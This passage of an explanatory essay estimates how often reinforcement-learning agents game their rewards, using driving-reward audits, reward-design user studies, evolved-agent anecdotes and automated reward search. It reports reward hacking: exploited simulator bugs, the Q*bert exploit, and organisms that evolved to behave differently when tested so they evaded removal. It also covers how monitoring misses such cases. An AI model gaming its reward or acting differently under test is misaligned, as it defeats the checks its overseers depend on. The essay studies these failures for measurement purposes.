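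Two results from Pan and colleagues are harder to classify. In the video game Riverraid, they rewarded a plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true objective. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running. But better agents generally scored higher on both measures, so they marked this reward function as causing no misalignment. In a simulated epidemic, they left political cost out of the reward. The larger network tightened restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They counted this as misalignment because strict rules are unpopular when few people seem ill, although a public health official might well call the early restrictions good policy.

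| Case | Observer's judgment | Loophole test | Fall in the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped on the side road | Gaming | Gaming | Gaming |
| Plane frozen by a bug | Gaming | Probably gaming | Not gaming, for the reward function as a whole |
| Early epidemic restrictions | Probably not gaming | Gaming, if early restrictions are the fault | Gaming |
| Racing car that keeps to the centre | Probably not gaming | Gaming | Depends on the baseline |
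| Agent that never learned the task | Not gaming | Not gaming | Not gaming |

Pan and colleagues gave the first three verdicts in the last column, and Knox and colleagues called the racing car's behavior a loophole. The other entries are inferences from the tests. A column for the formal definition would not distinguish the rows, since the reward in every row could almost certainly be gamed.

It is also unclear whether the reward or the environment is at fault in the case of the frozen plane. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards, which the designer has to rewrite, from environments with bugs or missing constraints, which need their own repairs. It calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together. A count of flawed reward functions might leave the plane out, but a count of runs with gaming should include it.

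A fall in the true objective is the best main test for producing a rate that other researchers can check. Researchers who use it should state the true objective, the baseline and the smallest drop that counts. The loophole test can then show which flagged cases come from the reward and which from poor learning. People still need to watch some of the behavior, because a written objective misses faults that nobody thought to score.

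### One data set, three rates

In a hypothetical example, a group writes 20 reward functions and trains five agents on each, using a different random seed every time, for a total of 100 training runs. The group records 50 episodes of each trained policy, or 5,000 in all. Gaming appears under 6 of the functions, in 12 of the runs, and in half the episodes of those 12 runs.

| Unit | With gaming | Total | Rate | Question it answers |
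|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions | 6 | 20 | 30% | How often does a reward function lead to gaming in at least one of five runs? |
| Training runs | 12 | 100 | 12% | How likely is a single run to produce a policy that games? |
| Episodes | 300 | 5,000 | 6% | How likely is somebody who watches one random episode to see gaming? |

All three rates are correct. A designer writing a new reward function would want the first, someone about to train a single agent would want the second, and someone who has to deal with the agent's behaviour in every episode would want the third.

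The rate per reward function depends on the number of runs. Under the six functions that led to gaming, 12 of the 30 runs involved it, or 40%. If the group had trained only one agent per function, it could have expected to see gaming under about 2.4 of those six, which is 12% of all 20 functions. More runs could raise the 30% but not lower it, because each run under a function is another chance for gaming to appear. The rate per run doesn't tend to rise as runs are added.

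Pan and colleagues' results show the same effect in real data. The true objective fell under five of the nine reward functions (56%), and three of the four environments had at least one such function (75%). For a separate test of detectors, the team left out ambiguous policies, and one researcher labelled the remaining 74 by their true scores, calling 38 problematic (51%). Counting the frozen plane as gaming would raise the first two figures to 67% and 100%.

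Even with the same unit, the choice of environment can change the rate. In the grid world used by Booth and colleagues, 83% of the 30 participants submitted a reward function that was valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but 47% submitted one that was valid when they were in opposite corners. The share of participants with a flawed function was therefore 17% in the first layout and 53% in the second.

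The rate in the invented data set can also be calculated per designer. If four people wrote five functions each, the six that led to gaming could have come from as few as two of them or from all four, so the rate per designer could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. If each designer then keeps one function that never led to gaming, trains a final policy on it and discards the rest, the rate among the final policies is zero, even though 30% of the functions led to gaming.

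## Estimating how many reward functions are flawed and how many flaws are fixed before publication

A published reward function is usually the last of several drafts, so published work can appear free of gaming even if many earlier drafts led to it. Knox and colleagues checked published reward functions for autonomous driving by calculation, without training any agents. Booth and colleagues watched practitioners write reward functions and then tested the ones they submitted. Both studies count flawed reward functions rather than cases of gaming.

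### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Thirteen were all the papers they could find in leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals when they began. The other six came from respected venues that focus on autonomous driving. They did not choose any paper because its agent had failed in a funny way, so their sample, unlike Krakovna's list, can be used to estimate a rate.

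They chose 10 of the 19 for closer study, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and wrote to the authors for details the papers left out. Only one of the 10 papers gave the reward function, the discount factor (which sets how much less a later reward counts), the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. A reader relying on any of the other nine alone would have had to guess part of the problem the agent was solving.

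Much of the audit concerns reward shaping, which adds reward for behaviour the designer expects to help, on top of the reward for the outcome itself. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping and four did not, and they thought the other two were arguable. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to keep to the middle of the lane, overtake, steer straight or stay in the same lane. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically.

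Some methods of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged. Knox and colleagues closely studied 10 publications, including eight of the 13 with shaping, and none of those eight author teams discussed such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward. Shaping can still be harmless without a proof, so 13 in 19 is the share of publications with a known risk, and the share with a harmful flaw could be lower.

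### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues also ran a more direct test. It compares the return for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second outcome, so a sound reward function should give the parked car the higher return.

The reward function published with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, shows how the calculation works. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2 times the share of the car that is on the pavement or in the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 1 km.

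1. The car covers 500 metres before it crashes, which earns 500 points.
2. It has sped up from 0 to 60 km/h, which earns another 3.
3. The crash does the maximum damage, which costs 0.00002 points.
4. The car is entirely in the opposite lane when it crashes, which costs 2 points.
5. The drive that ends in a crash therefore earns 501 points, to the nearest whole number.
6. The parked car makes no progress and incurs no penalty, so it earns 0.

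The crash scores 501 points more than the parked car. The weight on collision damage would have to be about 25 million times larger for the parked car to score higher.

Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine of the 10 papers, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine reward functions (78%) gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven was for the racing game in the paper by Jaritz and colleagues, where crashing may be an acceptable risk. Without it, the count is six of eight. If the nine papers were a random sample of work on driving, the 95% interval would be about 40% to 97%. Knox and colleagues looked less closely at the reward functions in the other nine publications, but thought that a similar proportion would fail.

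The table gives the calculated returns for four of the reward functions. The scales differ, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

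The last column matters for estimating a base rate of gaming because it shows that, in all nine cases, a completed drive has a higher return than either a crash or a parked car. An agent that can drive safely to its destination would therefore earn the most by doing so, even under the seven reward functions that failed the test. The flaw matters for an agent that cannot yet drive safely, because it earns more by setting off and crashing than by staying parked.

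A car that crashes often under one of these reward functions may be exploiting the low penalty or may have learned badly, and published results seldom show which. Most of the eight closely studied papers with shaping compare policies by measures other than return. Knox and colleagues point out that this obscures how much the reward function contributed to frequent collisions and how much imperfect training did. The 78% is therefore a rate of flawed reward functions, and the rate of gaming in the same papers is unknown.

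### How many crashes the reward functions allow

Two reward functions passed the test, and Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash those two would accept. For the intersection in the table, let p be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return when:

**−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)**

The solution is p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.835, so driving earns more than parking as long as fewer than about one trip in six ends in a crash. Each trip covers about 20 metres, which puts the threshold at one collision every 0.11 km. For the other reward function that passed, the threshold is about one collision every kilometre. Under the seven that failed, driving earns more than parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

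For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash when they are over the legal alcohol limit. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would approve a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drivers. The comparison is rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume some of the route lengths, and because the human figures cover only collisions reported to the police, while a simulator may also count minor bumps. But the gap is large enough to remain despite such errors.

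A high collision penalty can teach an agent never to move. The agent correctly learns that it drives too badly to risk the penalty, so it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or beginning with a low penalty and raising it as the agent improves. Some of the low penalties in the audit may have been deliberate training aids of this kind, but a reader could tell only if the authors had stated the true reward separately.

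### Why the same papers show no blatant loopholes

Knox and colleagues saw no "blatantly catastrophic loopholes" in the work they reviewed, although most of the reward functions that could be scored had a serious flaw. Their one example of a loophole that an agent had learned was the racing car that always steered towards the centre of the track, and no publication reported a car that drove in circles to collect points.

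Knox and colleagues suggest that trial-and-error reward design may explain this, since the designer watches each trained agent before revising the reward. If a car drives in circles to collect progress points, the designer will probably notice and change the reward before publication. The eight author teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had all used some version of this method, starting with a weighted sum of several terms and then adjusting the weights or changing the terms by hand.

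Designers also use trial and error to write reward functions outside driving. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. This figure doesn't measure what share of revisions removed gaming, since a designer may also revise a reward to make the agent learn faster.

The explanation is plausible, but Knox and colleagues offer it with a "perhaps", and they did not count discarded drafts. The returns in the table suggest a different explanation. If a safe drive to the destination earns the most even under a flawed reward function, training may seldom have produced blatant gaming. The base rate depends heavily on which explanation is right, because many drafts with gaming preceded the 19 publications if designers caught the loopholes, but perhaps only a few did if the flaws were mostly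 harmless in training. Only a record of the drafts could show which it was.

Trial and error is also limited, because it repairs only the failures that somebody has encountered. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes the process for a self-driving car. An engineer picks some representative traffic situations and writes a reward function that works in all of them. Testing eventually turns up a new situation in which the car behaves badly, so the engineer adds it to the set and revises the function. The paper notes that for many systems this process never ends. The car, for example, keeps encountering road layouts or traffic that nobody foresaw, including after deployment.

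Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used while adjusting the reward. If so, agents would find loopholes that take a lot of training to discover only after the designer had stopped revising the reward. They also point out that a designer tunes the reward to one learning algorithm, and other people may then use it with a different one.

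### Watching people write a reward function

Booth and colleagues' experiment is valuable because they recorded participants' draft reward functions as well as the final versions. They gave each of 30 people from four American research universities an hour to train the best agent they could in Hungry Thirsty, the grid world in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and wrote a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Everyone received $40, and those who trained the ten best agents received another $10.

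Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and only two people used only one. Almost all participants (97%) used shaping, although every available algorithm could have learned from the plain objective of not being hungry.

Booth and colleagues tested the submissions with value iteration, which calculates the best action in every state when the rules of the environment are known. They counted a reward function as valid in a layout if the resulting policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy for the true objective did. Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 (83%) were valid in the easy layout, where food and water were in adjacent corners, and 14 (47%) were valid in the hard layout, where they were in opposite corners.

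The first 12 participants worked on a six-by-six grid, and four of them (33%) wrote a reward function that was valid in the hard layout. Booth and colleagues saw them struggling and cut the grid to four by four. Ten of the remaining 18 participants (56%) then submitted a function that was valid in the hard layout. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

One participant's invalid reward function looks quite reasonable at first sight:

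| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 0.5 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |

The best state earns the most points and the worst state earns the fewest. But an agent that keeps drinking at the water collects about 0.5 points per step. To earn 1 point per step, it has to walk to the food, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. If it does, it cannot eat and has to go back to the water.

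On the smaller grid, the food is three steps from the water in the easy layout and nine in the hard one. The chance of getting there without becoming thirsty is 0.9³ (about 73%) in the easy layout and 0.9⁹ (about 39%) in the hard one. By a rough calculation that includes the walks back, an agent that goes for food averages about 0.6 points per step in the easy layout and about 0.4 in the hard one. Eating therefore yields more reward than drinking forever in the easy layout, but less in the hard one. A designer who tested the reward function only in the easy layout would find nothing wrong with it.

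The same participant commented during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. The reward function in the table has this fault. Most participants (83%) indicated that they were setting each reward by how good the state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues regard this as the main cause of the invalid functions.

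### What happened to the drafts

Trial and error may not have removed many of these flaws. The 30 participants wrote an average of 4.1 reward functions each, or about 123 drafts including the final versions. Of the distinct reward functions from the sessions, 107 were valid in easy layouts, and Booth and colleagues reused them. If both figures describe the same sessions, at least about 85% of drafts were valid in an easy layout, close to the 83% of final versions. There is no matching figure for the hard layout, where revision had more flaws to remove.

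The discarded drafts were sometimes better than the submitted ones. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a function that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. With one of those algorithms, one participant's discarded function scored 138,092 on the true objective over all of training, while the submitted function scored 1,031.

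Not every discarded draft is a case of gaming that somebody caught. About half of the participants named an error before they changed a reward function. Others were just trying different numbers, and participants typically kept editing even when they already had a valid function.

The experiment is limited evidence about reward functions in general. It used one toy environment and gave people one hour. Twenty-nine of the 30 participants were students, seven of them undergraduates, and anyone who had passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth could qualify as an expert. Professionals with weeks to work might do much better. On the other hand, reward functions for most real tasks need more than four numbers, and their designers have no exact statement of the true objective to check against, so the rate of flawed functions could also be higher.

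The shares of invalid functions also measure how often reward functions are flawed, not how often agents game them, because value iteration finds the best policy for a reward function whether or not a learning agent would.

### Recent studies of unaided reward design

Two newer studies tested a tool for reward designers, and their control groups show how well practitioners do without it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with at least a master's degree to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which an agent has to land a spacecraft between two flags. An expert had marked the better flight in each of 148 pairs of recorded flights, and the participants were given 15 of those pairs, chosen at random. Whenever they changed a weight, they saw the new returns for both flights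 in each pair.

Five participants with no other help adjusted the weights 50 times on average, but agents trained on their final reward functions touched down on the landing pad in only 20% of test episodes. The other six also saw a score for how closely their reward function agreed with the expert's choices. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time.

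The average success rate was 20%, with a standard error of 0.20, which is about the largest possible for five success rates with that average. One participant's reward function must therefore have worked almost every time and the other four almost never. Four failures out of five would be a high rate of flawed reward functions, but the sample is tiny. A missed landing is also not necessarily gaming, since the craft may have hovered to collect points, but the agent may also simply never have learned to fly.

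The 50 adjustments in Lunar Lander are hard to compare with the 4.1 reward functions per person in Hungry Thirsty, because Lunar Lander participants could change one weight and see the result at once, whereas Hungry Thirsty participants had to train an agent to see what a new function did. The number of drafts behind a final reward function depends on how much time and effort each trial takes and on whether a change to one weight counts as a new draft. Anyone estimating a rate of gaming per draft has to specify both.

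An earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), tested how well 11 practitioners could pick the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. The functions were taken or adapted from those that Booth and colleagues had collected, and participants also had videos of 12 episodes, ranked from best to worst. Without further help, they picked the function that produced better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance, though three got every choice right. When participants also had the same kind of agreement score as in Lunar Lander, they were right 93% of the time.

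Most people are evidently poor at finding a reward function's flaws by reading it, which helps explain why designers rely on training an agent and watching it. Both studies were small, and each tested the researchers' own tool against an unaided group, so other researchers need to replicate the unaided results.

### Practitioners' accounts of routine fixes

Outside experiments, researchers rarely record the fixes they make. Irpan's story of the robot hand and the hammer includes two failed rewards in a row, but he warns that his essay mostly cites recent papers from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI, because that work was most visible to him. He says he must have missed older research and work from other institutions, so we can't use his examples to estimate how often an ordinary laboratory has to repair a reward.

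Some accounts of fixes have nothing to do with gaming. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* is one practitioner's record of a project that used a reward predictor, a neural network that compares pairs of video clips. While tidying the code at the end, the author noticed that the network was randomly switching off different units for the two clips in a pair, so it processed them differently. Correcting the mistake broke training completely, although the network's predictions were just as accurate as before.

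This was a programming error, so anyone counting repaired rewards would have to leave it out of a count of gaming. It does show that a fault can be discovered late and by accident. The agent had been learning well, so there was no strange behaviour to prompt a search, and the author might easily have finished the project without noticing the error.

Authors sometimes publish the alternative reward functions they compared. The racing paper by Jaritz and colleagues, for example, evaluated four, one that rewarded only speed along the road and three that added shaping. But authors choose which alternatives to publish, and they are unlikely to include a version that failed early, so a collection of these comparisons would miss many of the flawed drafts needed to estimate a base rate.

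### The flaws that survive inspection

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much inspections can lower the rate of gaming. Suppose that designers write 1,000 draft reward functions and that agents game 400 of them. The designers watch a video of each trained agent and catch 70% of the gamed drafts, so they discard 280 and miss 120. A second inspection before publication catches 70% of those 120, which leaves 36. The 600 drafts without gaming all pass. Of the 636 reward functions that survive, 36 are gamed, so the rate falls from 40% to about 5.7%.

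In general, let f be the share of drafts that agents game, c the chance that an inspection catches a gamed draft, and k the number of inspections. The share of surviving reward functions that agents game is then:

**f(1 − c)ᵏ ÷ [f(1 − c)ᵏ + (1 − f)]**

Some gamed drafts are probably easier to catch than others, but the formula assumes they are all equally easy. For example, a car that drives in circles is easier to spot on video than one that brakes slightly too late. Suppose that half of the 400 gamed drafts are blatant and each inspection catches 95% of them, while the other half are subtle and each inspection catches 45%. The first inspection still catches 70% overall, but after two inspections about 61 gamed drafts survive instead of 36, and nearly all of them are subtle.

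Inspections can also overlap. If the same person watches the same video twice, the second viewing may catch nothing new.

| Assumption about the two inspections | Gamed functions that survive | All functions that survive | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each catches 70% of whatever gaming remains | 36 | 636 | 5.7% |
| Half of the gaming is blatant and half is subtle | 61 | 661 | 9.2% |
| The second catches nothing that the first missed | 120 | 720 | 16.7% |

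Designers may also discard good drafts, as participants did in Hungry Thirsty. If each inspection in the first row also removed 10% of the drafts without gaming, only 486 of those drafts would survive, and the gamed share would rise from 5.7% to 6.9%.

We can't use published reward functions to estimate how many drafts were gamed without knowing what share of gamed drafts the inspections caught. Suppose that agents game 1% of published functions. If inspections caught 91% of gamed drafts, as in the first row, about 10% of drafts were gamed. If they caught 99%, about half were.

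The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from finding no loopholes in the driving papers. If agents gamed 5.7% of published reward functions, a random set of 19 would contain no gamed function about one time in three. Knox and colleagues may also have missed cases, because they worked from papers and correspondence, and the people who trained the agents had already missed any gaming left in those papers.

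A rate for newly written reward functions, whether drafts or final versions, also cannot be applied directly to all training runs. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most research in the field reports results on established benchmarks with ready-made reward functions. Many people have trained agents on those benchmarks, so they have had far more chances to notice a flaw in a standard reward function than in a new one. A company that writes its own reward function for a new product has only its own staff to find the flaws, and Roy describes the choice of reward in such applications as a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

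## Finding gaming in trained agents, and correcting for what is missed

A count of flawed reward functions does not show how many agents exploited them. Researchers usually learn whether an agent did so by watching rollouts, and in trial-and-error reward design the person watching is normally the one who designed the reward. Viewers see only what the camera shows in the episodes they choose to watch, and they often look closely only when something seems odd.

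### What prompts a closer look

The discovery of the Q\*bert bug shows how scores and video can be used together to find gaming. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, which makes many random changes to a network's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that score best. They trained three times on each game and played 30 evaluation episodes with each final policy. The three Q\*bert policies averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points.

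Chrabaszcz and colleagues say they learned what the agents were doing through "visual inspection". One agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million, for reasons the researchers could not explain. They don't say whether they noticed the score or the video first, but an average score about 16 times that of the next-best run would have been hard to overlook. According to the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", although he did not know the code of the version the researchers used.

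A second Q\*bert agent repeatedly jumped off the platform to lure an enemy to its death. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but scored enough points to earn another. The anecdote collection by Lehman and colleagues, which Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote, instead attributes the trick to a bug that stopped the game from counting the lost life. The two accounts disagree on whether the agent was using the game's ordinary scoring rules or a programming error. The trick was easy to see on video, but the video did not show why it worked.

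Other stories in the collection also begin with a surprising number. Peter Krcah wanted his simulated creatures to jump, but they grew into tall towers instead, so he changed the fitness function to measure how high a creature raised the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw that they had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole upwards and fell head first, without jumping.

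In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, and they differed greatly from one another. This made him suspicious before he had seen any strange behaviour. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. Some solutions applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded a force of zero, which it scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

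A suspicious result can be genuine, so counting every one as gaming would produce false positives. Babak Hodjat's team evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that passes on one selected input signal, and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team suspected an exploit, but the solution was correct in every possible case when they tested it. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

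These results stood out because they were far better than anyone expected. Researchers probably wouldn't have investigated an exploit that raised the score by 5%, since two training runs without exploits can easily differ by more than that. The chance of noticing a case, d in the five-factor model, therefore depends on how much the exploit raises the score as well as on how strange it looks. Researchers may also watch agents with ordinary scores to make a video for a paper or a talk, but they are likely to choose an agent that makes a good video.

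### What watching misses

Large, silly movements are easy to see, but other behaviour may take expertise to judge. Marc Schoenauer used digital evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological measure, and the experimenters were delighted. But when an expert looked at the proposed layouts, which were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, he or she said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data would accept them.

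Some exploits look like competence to anyone who watches only the agent's behaviour. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by reversing its previous choice. The researchers discovered the trick by analysing the networks, and fixed it by presenting the objects in random order.

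An exploit may also appear in only some episodes. The Q\*bert agent with the highest average failed to trigger the blinking platforms in 22 of its 30 evaluation episodes, although only the starting conditions varied. A person who watched one of the 30 episodes, chosen at random, would have had a 73% chance of missing the bug. Watching five independent episodes would reduce that chance to 0.73⁵, or about 21%, and watching ten would reduce it to about 4%.

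Rarer behaviour is practically impossible to find this way. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained five simulated humanoids to stand without falling and counted how many random episodes it took to find a fall. The median was 110,000. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would require about 330,000 episodes, more than the 300,000 used for training. A simulated car that hit a wall about once in 1,000 episodes would also look safe in a handful of videos.

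Uesato and colleagues got round this by training a second network to predict which starting positions would lead to failure. They trained it on data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often, and then tested the final agent from the riskiest positions. The median search for a fall took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The method may not transfer well from falls and crashes to gaming, because it needs a clear rule for what counts as a failure and assumes that weaker agents fail in similar ways. The second assumption did not hold in Pan and colleagues' traffic task, where only the larger networks learned to stop their cars on the side road.

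A test that decides which agents survive can change the behaviour it is meant to detect. To keep digital organisms from evolving faster replication, Charles Ofria tested every new mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster. Replication rates levelled off and then began to rise again. Ofria had always given the organisms the same inputs in the test, and they had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. He changed the inputs to match the main environment, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication, so some of them still passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent.

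### Automated reward search

Some researchers have begun to hand trial-and-error reward design to language models, which also changes who does the watching. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, compares six published methods of this kind and two new ones on 21 simulated robotics tasks. In most of them, a search works like this:

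1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes eight reward functions.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy under each one.
3. The method scores the policies and usually keeps the reward function behind the best one.
4. The language model revises the reward function, and the cycle runs five times, for 40 trained policies.

Results within one cycle can vary widely. In one search for a reward to teach a robot arm to press a button, the eight policies had success rates from 0% to 89%.

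The methods differ in how they score a policy. Supervised methods use a measure that comes with the benchmark, such as its reference reward. The benchmark's designers wrote this reward function, and the language model that writes the new ones is not shown it. Unsupervised methods use a model to score policies from images of their rollouts. In either case, a search can run without anyone watching the discarded policies.

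Before training, the researchers also checked whether each candidate reward function gave a scripted expert more reward than a random policy. None of roughly 600 candidates failed. Knox and colleagues found something similar in driving, where a completed trip always received more reward than a crash or a parked car. But a check that compares only an expert and a random policy cannot rule out a third behaviour that scores higher than the expert.

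Automated search could eventually help supply the missing denominator, because software can save every draft and every policy, which human designers rarely do. Someone would still have to classify them, however. The comparison produced more than 50,000 policies, from about 1,500 searches that mostly trained 40 policies each, while the human study covered 257 video clips.

### How two raters judged the policies

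Two of the paper's authors rated the clips, each showing a single episode. They gave each clip one score out of five for completion, meaning how fully the agent achieved the task, and another for naturalness, meaning how closely its behaviour matched the way they expected the task to be done. They saw the clips in random order without knowing which method had produced each one, but they knew the purpose of the study. They provided 300 usable sets of ratings, including 18 for clips shown a second time, and set aside another 13 because they could not judge the clip.

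The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's own score for the same episode. Both averages are on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means the two measures put the clips in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (simple tasks for a robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
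| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax (a robot that helps a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The ratings followed the score best on Meta-World, which makes sense because people can see whether a drawer is open. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark. They saw the robot's arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but from that distance they often could not tell whether the tool was touching the right spot. On HumanoidBench, they were much harsher than the benchmark, because the reference reward is given for moving forward upright and they did not regard the movements as walking.

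A video can hide a serious problem with a policy. In one Assistax example, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax measure of patient preferences, and a log of contact forces would also have revealed the problem immediately.

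The two raters agreed well on completion, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but less well on naturalness, at 0.54. These figures come from only 24 and 17 comparisons respectively, and the raters had worked on the same paper, so raters with no such connection might agree less. The correlations also don't show whether one rater was consistently stricter than the other. The two gave identical completion scores 42% of the time.

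The result closest to a rate of gaming comes from HumanoidBench, where 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward and raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also scripted two policies by hand to check whether the reward was at fault. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. This is strong evidence of a flaw in the reference reward, but not of how often agents exploit it.

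Neither 9 in 67 (13%) nor 9 in 9 can serve as a base rate. The researchers chose clips to cover a range of benchmark scores within each task, so the number of high-scoring policies depends partly on their selection, and a random sample from the same searches could have contained many more or many fewer. All nine high-scoring policies looked unnatural, but this does not distinguish them from the rest, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible. Policies that earned little reward also looked unnatural, and many of those were presumably just bad at walking.

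A policy can also look unnatural without having gamed anything. A humanoid that flails its arms but moves forward at the right speed is, like the cartwheeling cheetah, a case of gaming only if the designer cared about the gait. Behaviour can differ from what the rater expected because of gaming, weak training or a harmless but unusual solution, and the naturalness score does not distinguish between these causes.

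It is also unclear which reward such a policy would have gamed. The agents trained only on reward functions written by a language model, but on HumanoidBench the supervised methods used the reference reward to choose between candidates. A search can exploit a flaw in a measure by repeatedly keeping the policy that scores highest on it, even if no agent trains on that measure directly. A researcher estimating a base rate therefore has to say whether the policy gamed its own training reward or the search as a whole gamed the reference reward.

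### Alternatives to watching

A held-out metric is a measure of the true objective that plays no part in training, like the true scores in the experiments by Pan and colleagues. It lets a researcher check thousands of policies without choosing which videos to watch, and it can include quantities such as force. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier example in which Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents against a fixed model of the reward. The agents reached high predicted scores but low actual game scores.

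A held-out metric measures only what its designers thought to include, and it may be unavailable outside a simulation. Pan and colleagues point out that in traffic control or epidemic policy, the true objective may be observable only occasionally, or never. The metric also stops being an independent check once a search uses it to select policies, as the supervised methods did with the reference reward, because the search can then exploit it too.

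Pan and colleagues tested anomaly detectors for cases where no true score is available. Each detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one that people have checked and found acceptable. It runs the unknown policy, compares at regular intervals the probabilities that the two policies give to each action, and combines the differences into an anomaly score. The more the unknown policy differs from the trusted one, the more suspicious it appears.

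They measured each detector by the chance that it gave a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A detector that used the average difference reached 89% on one traffic task but only 45% on the epidemic task. Another, which used the range of the differences, reached 88% on the epidemic task but 57% on a different traffic task. Every detector they reported fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. The test was also easier than real use, because it left out policies that were hard to label.

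Because a detector of this kind measures how much a policy differs from a trusted one, it may flag a policy that has found a better legitimate solution and miss a gaming policy that differs only by a small bias. To estimate a rate, a researcher also has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as gaming. A lower threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alarms.

A model judge is a language model that can look at images and rate behaviour, much as a person would. Researchers also use such judges on language-model agents, where the judge reads text instead of viewing video. In the robotics searches, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received 20 evenly spaced frames from a rollout. Most episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so the frames were about 50 steps apart and the judge could easily miss a brief exploit. The judge also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome.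 People noticed this when they inspected the clips, and the researchers then rendered them again.

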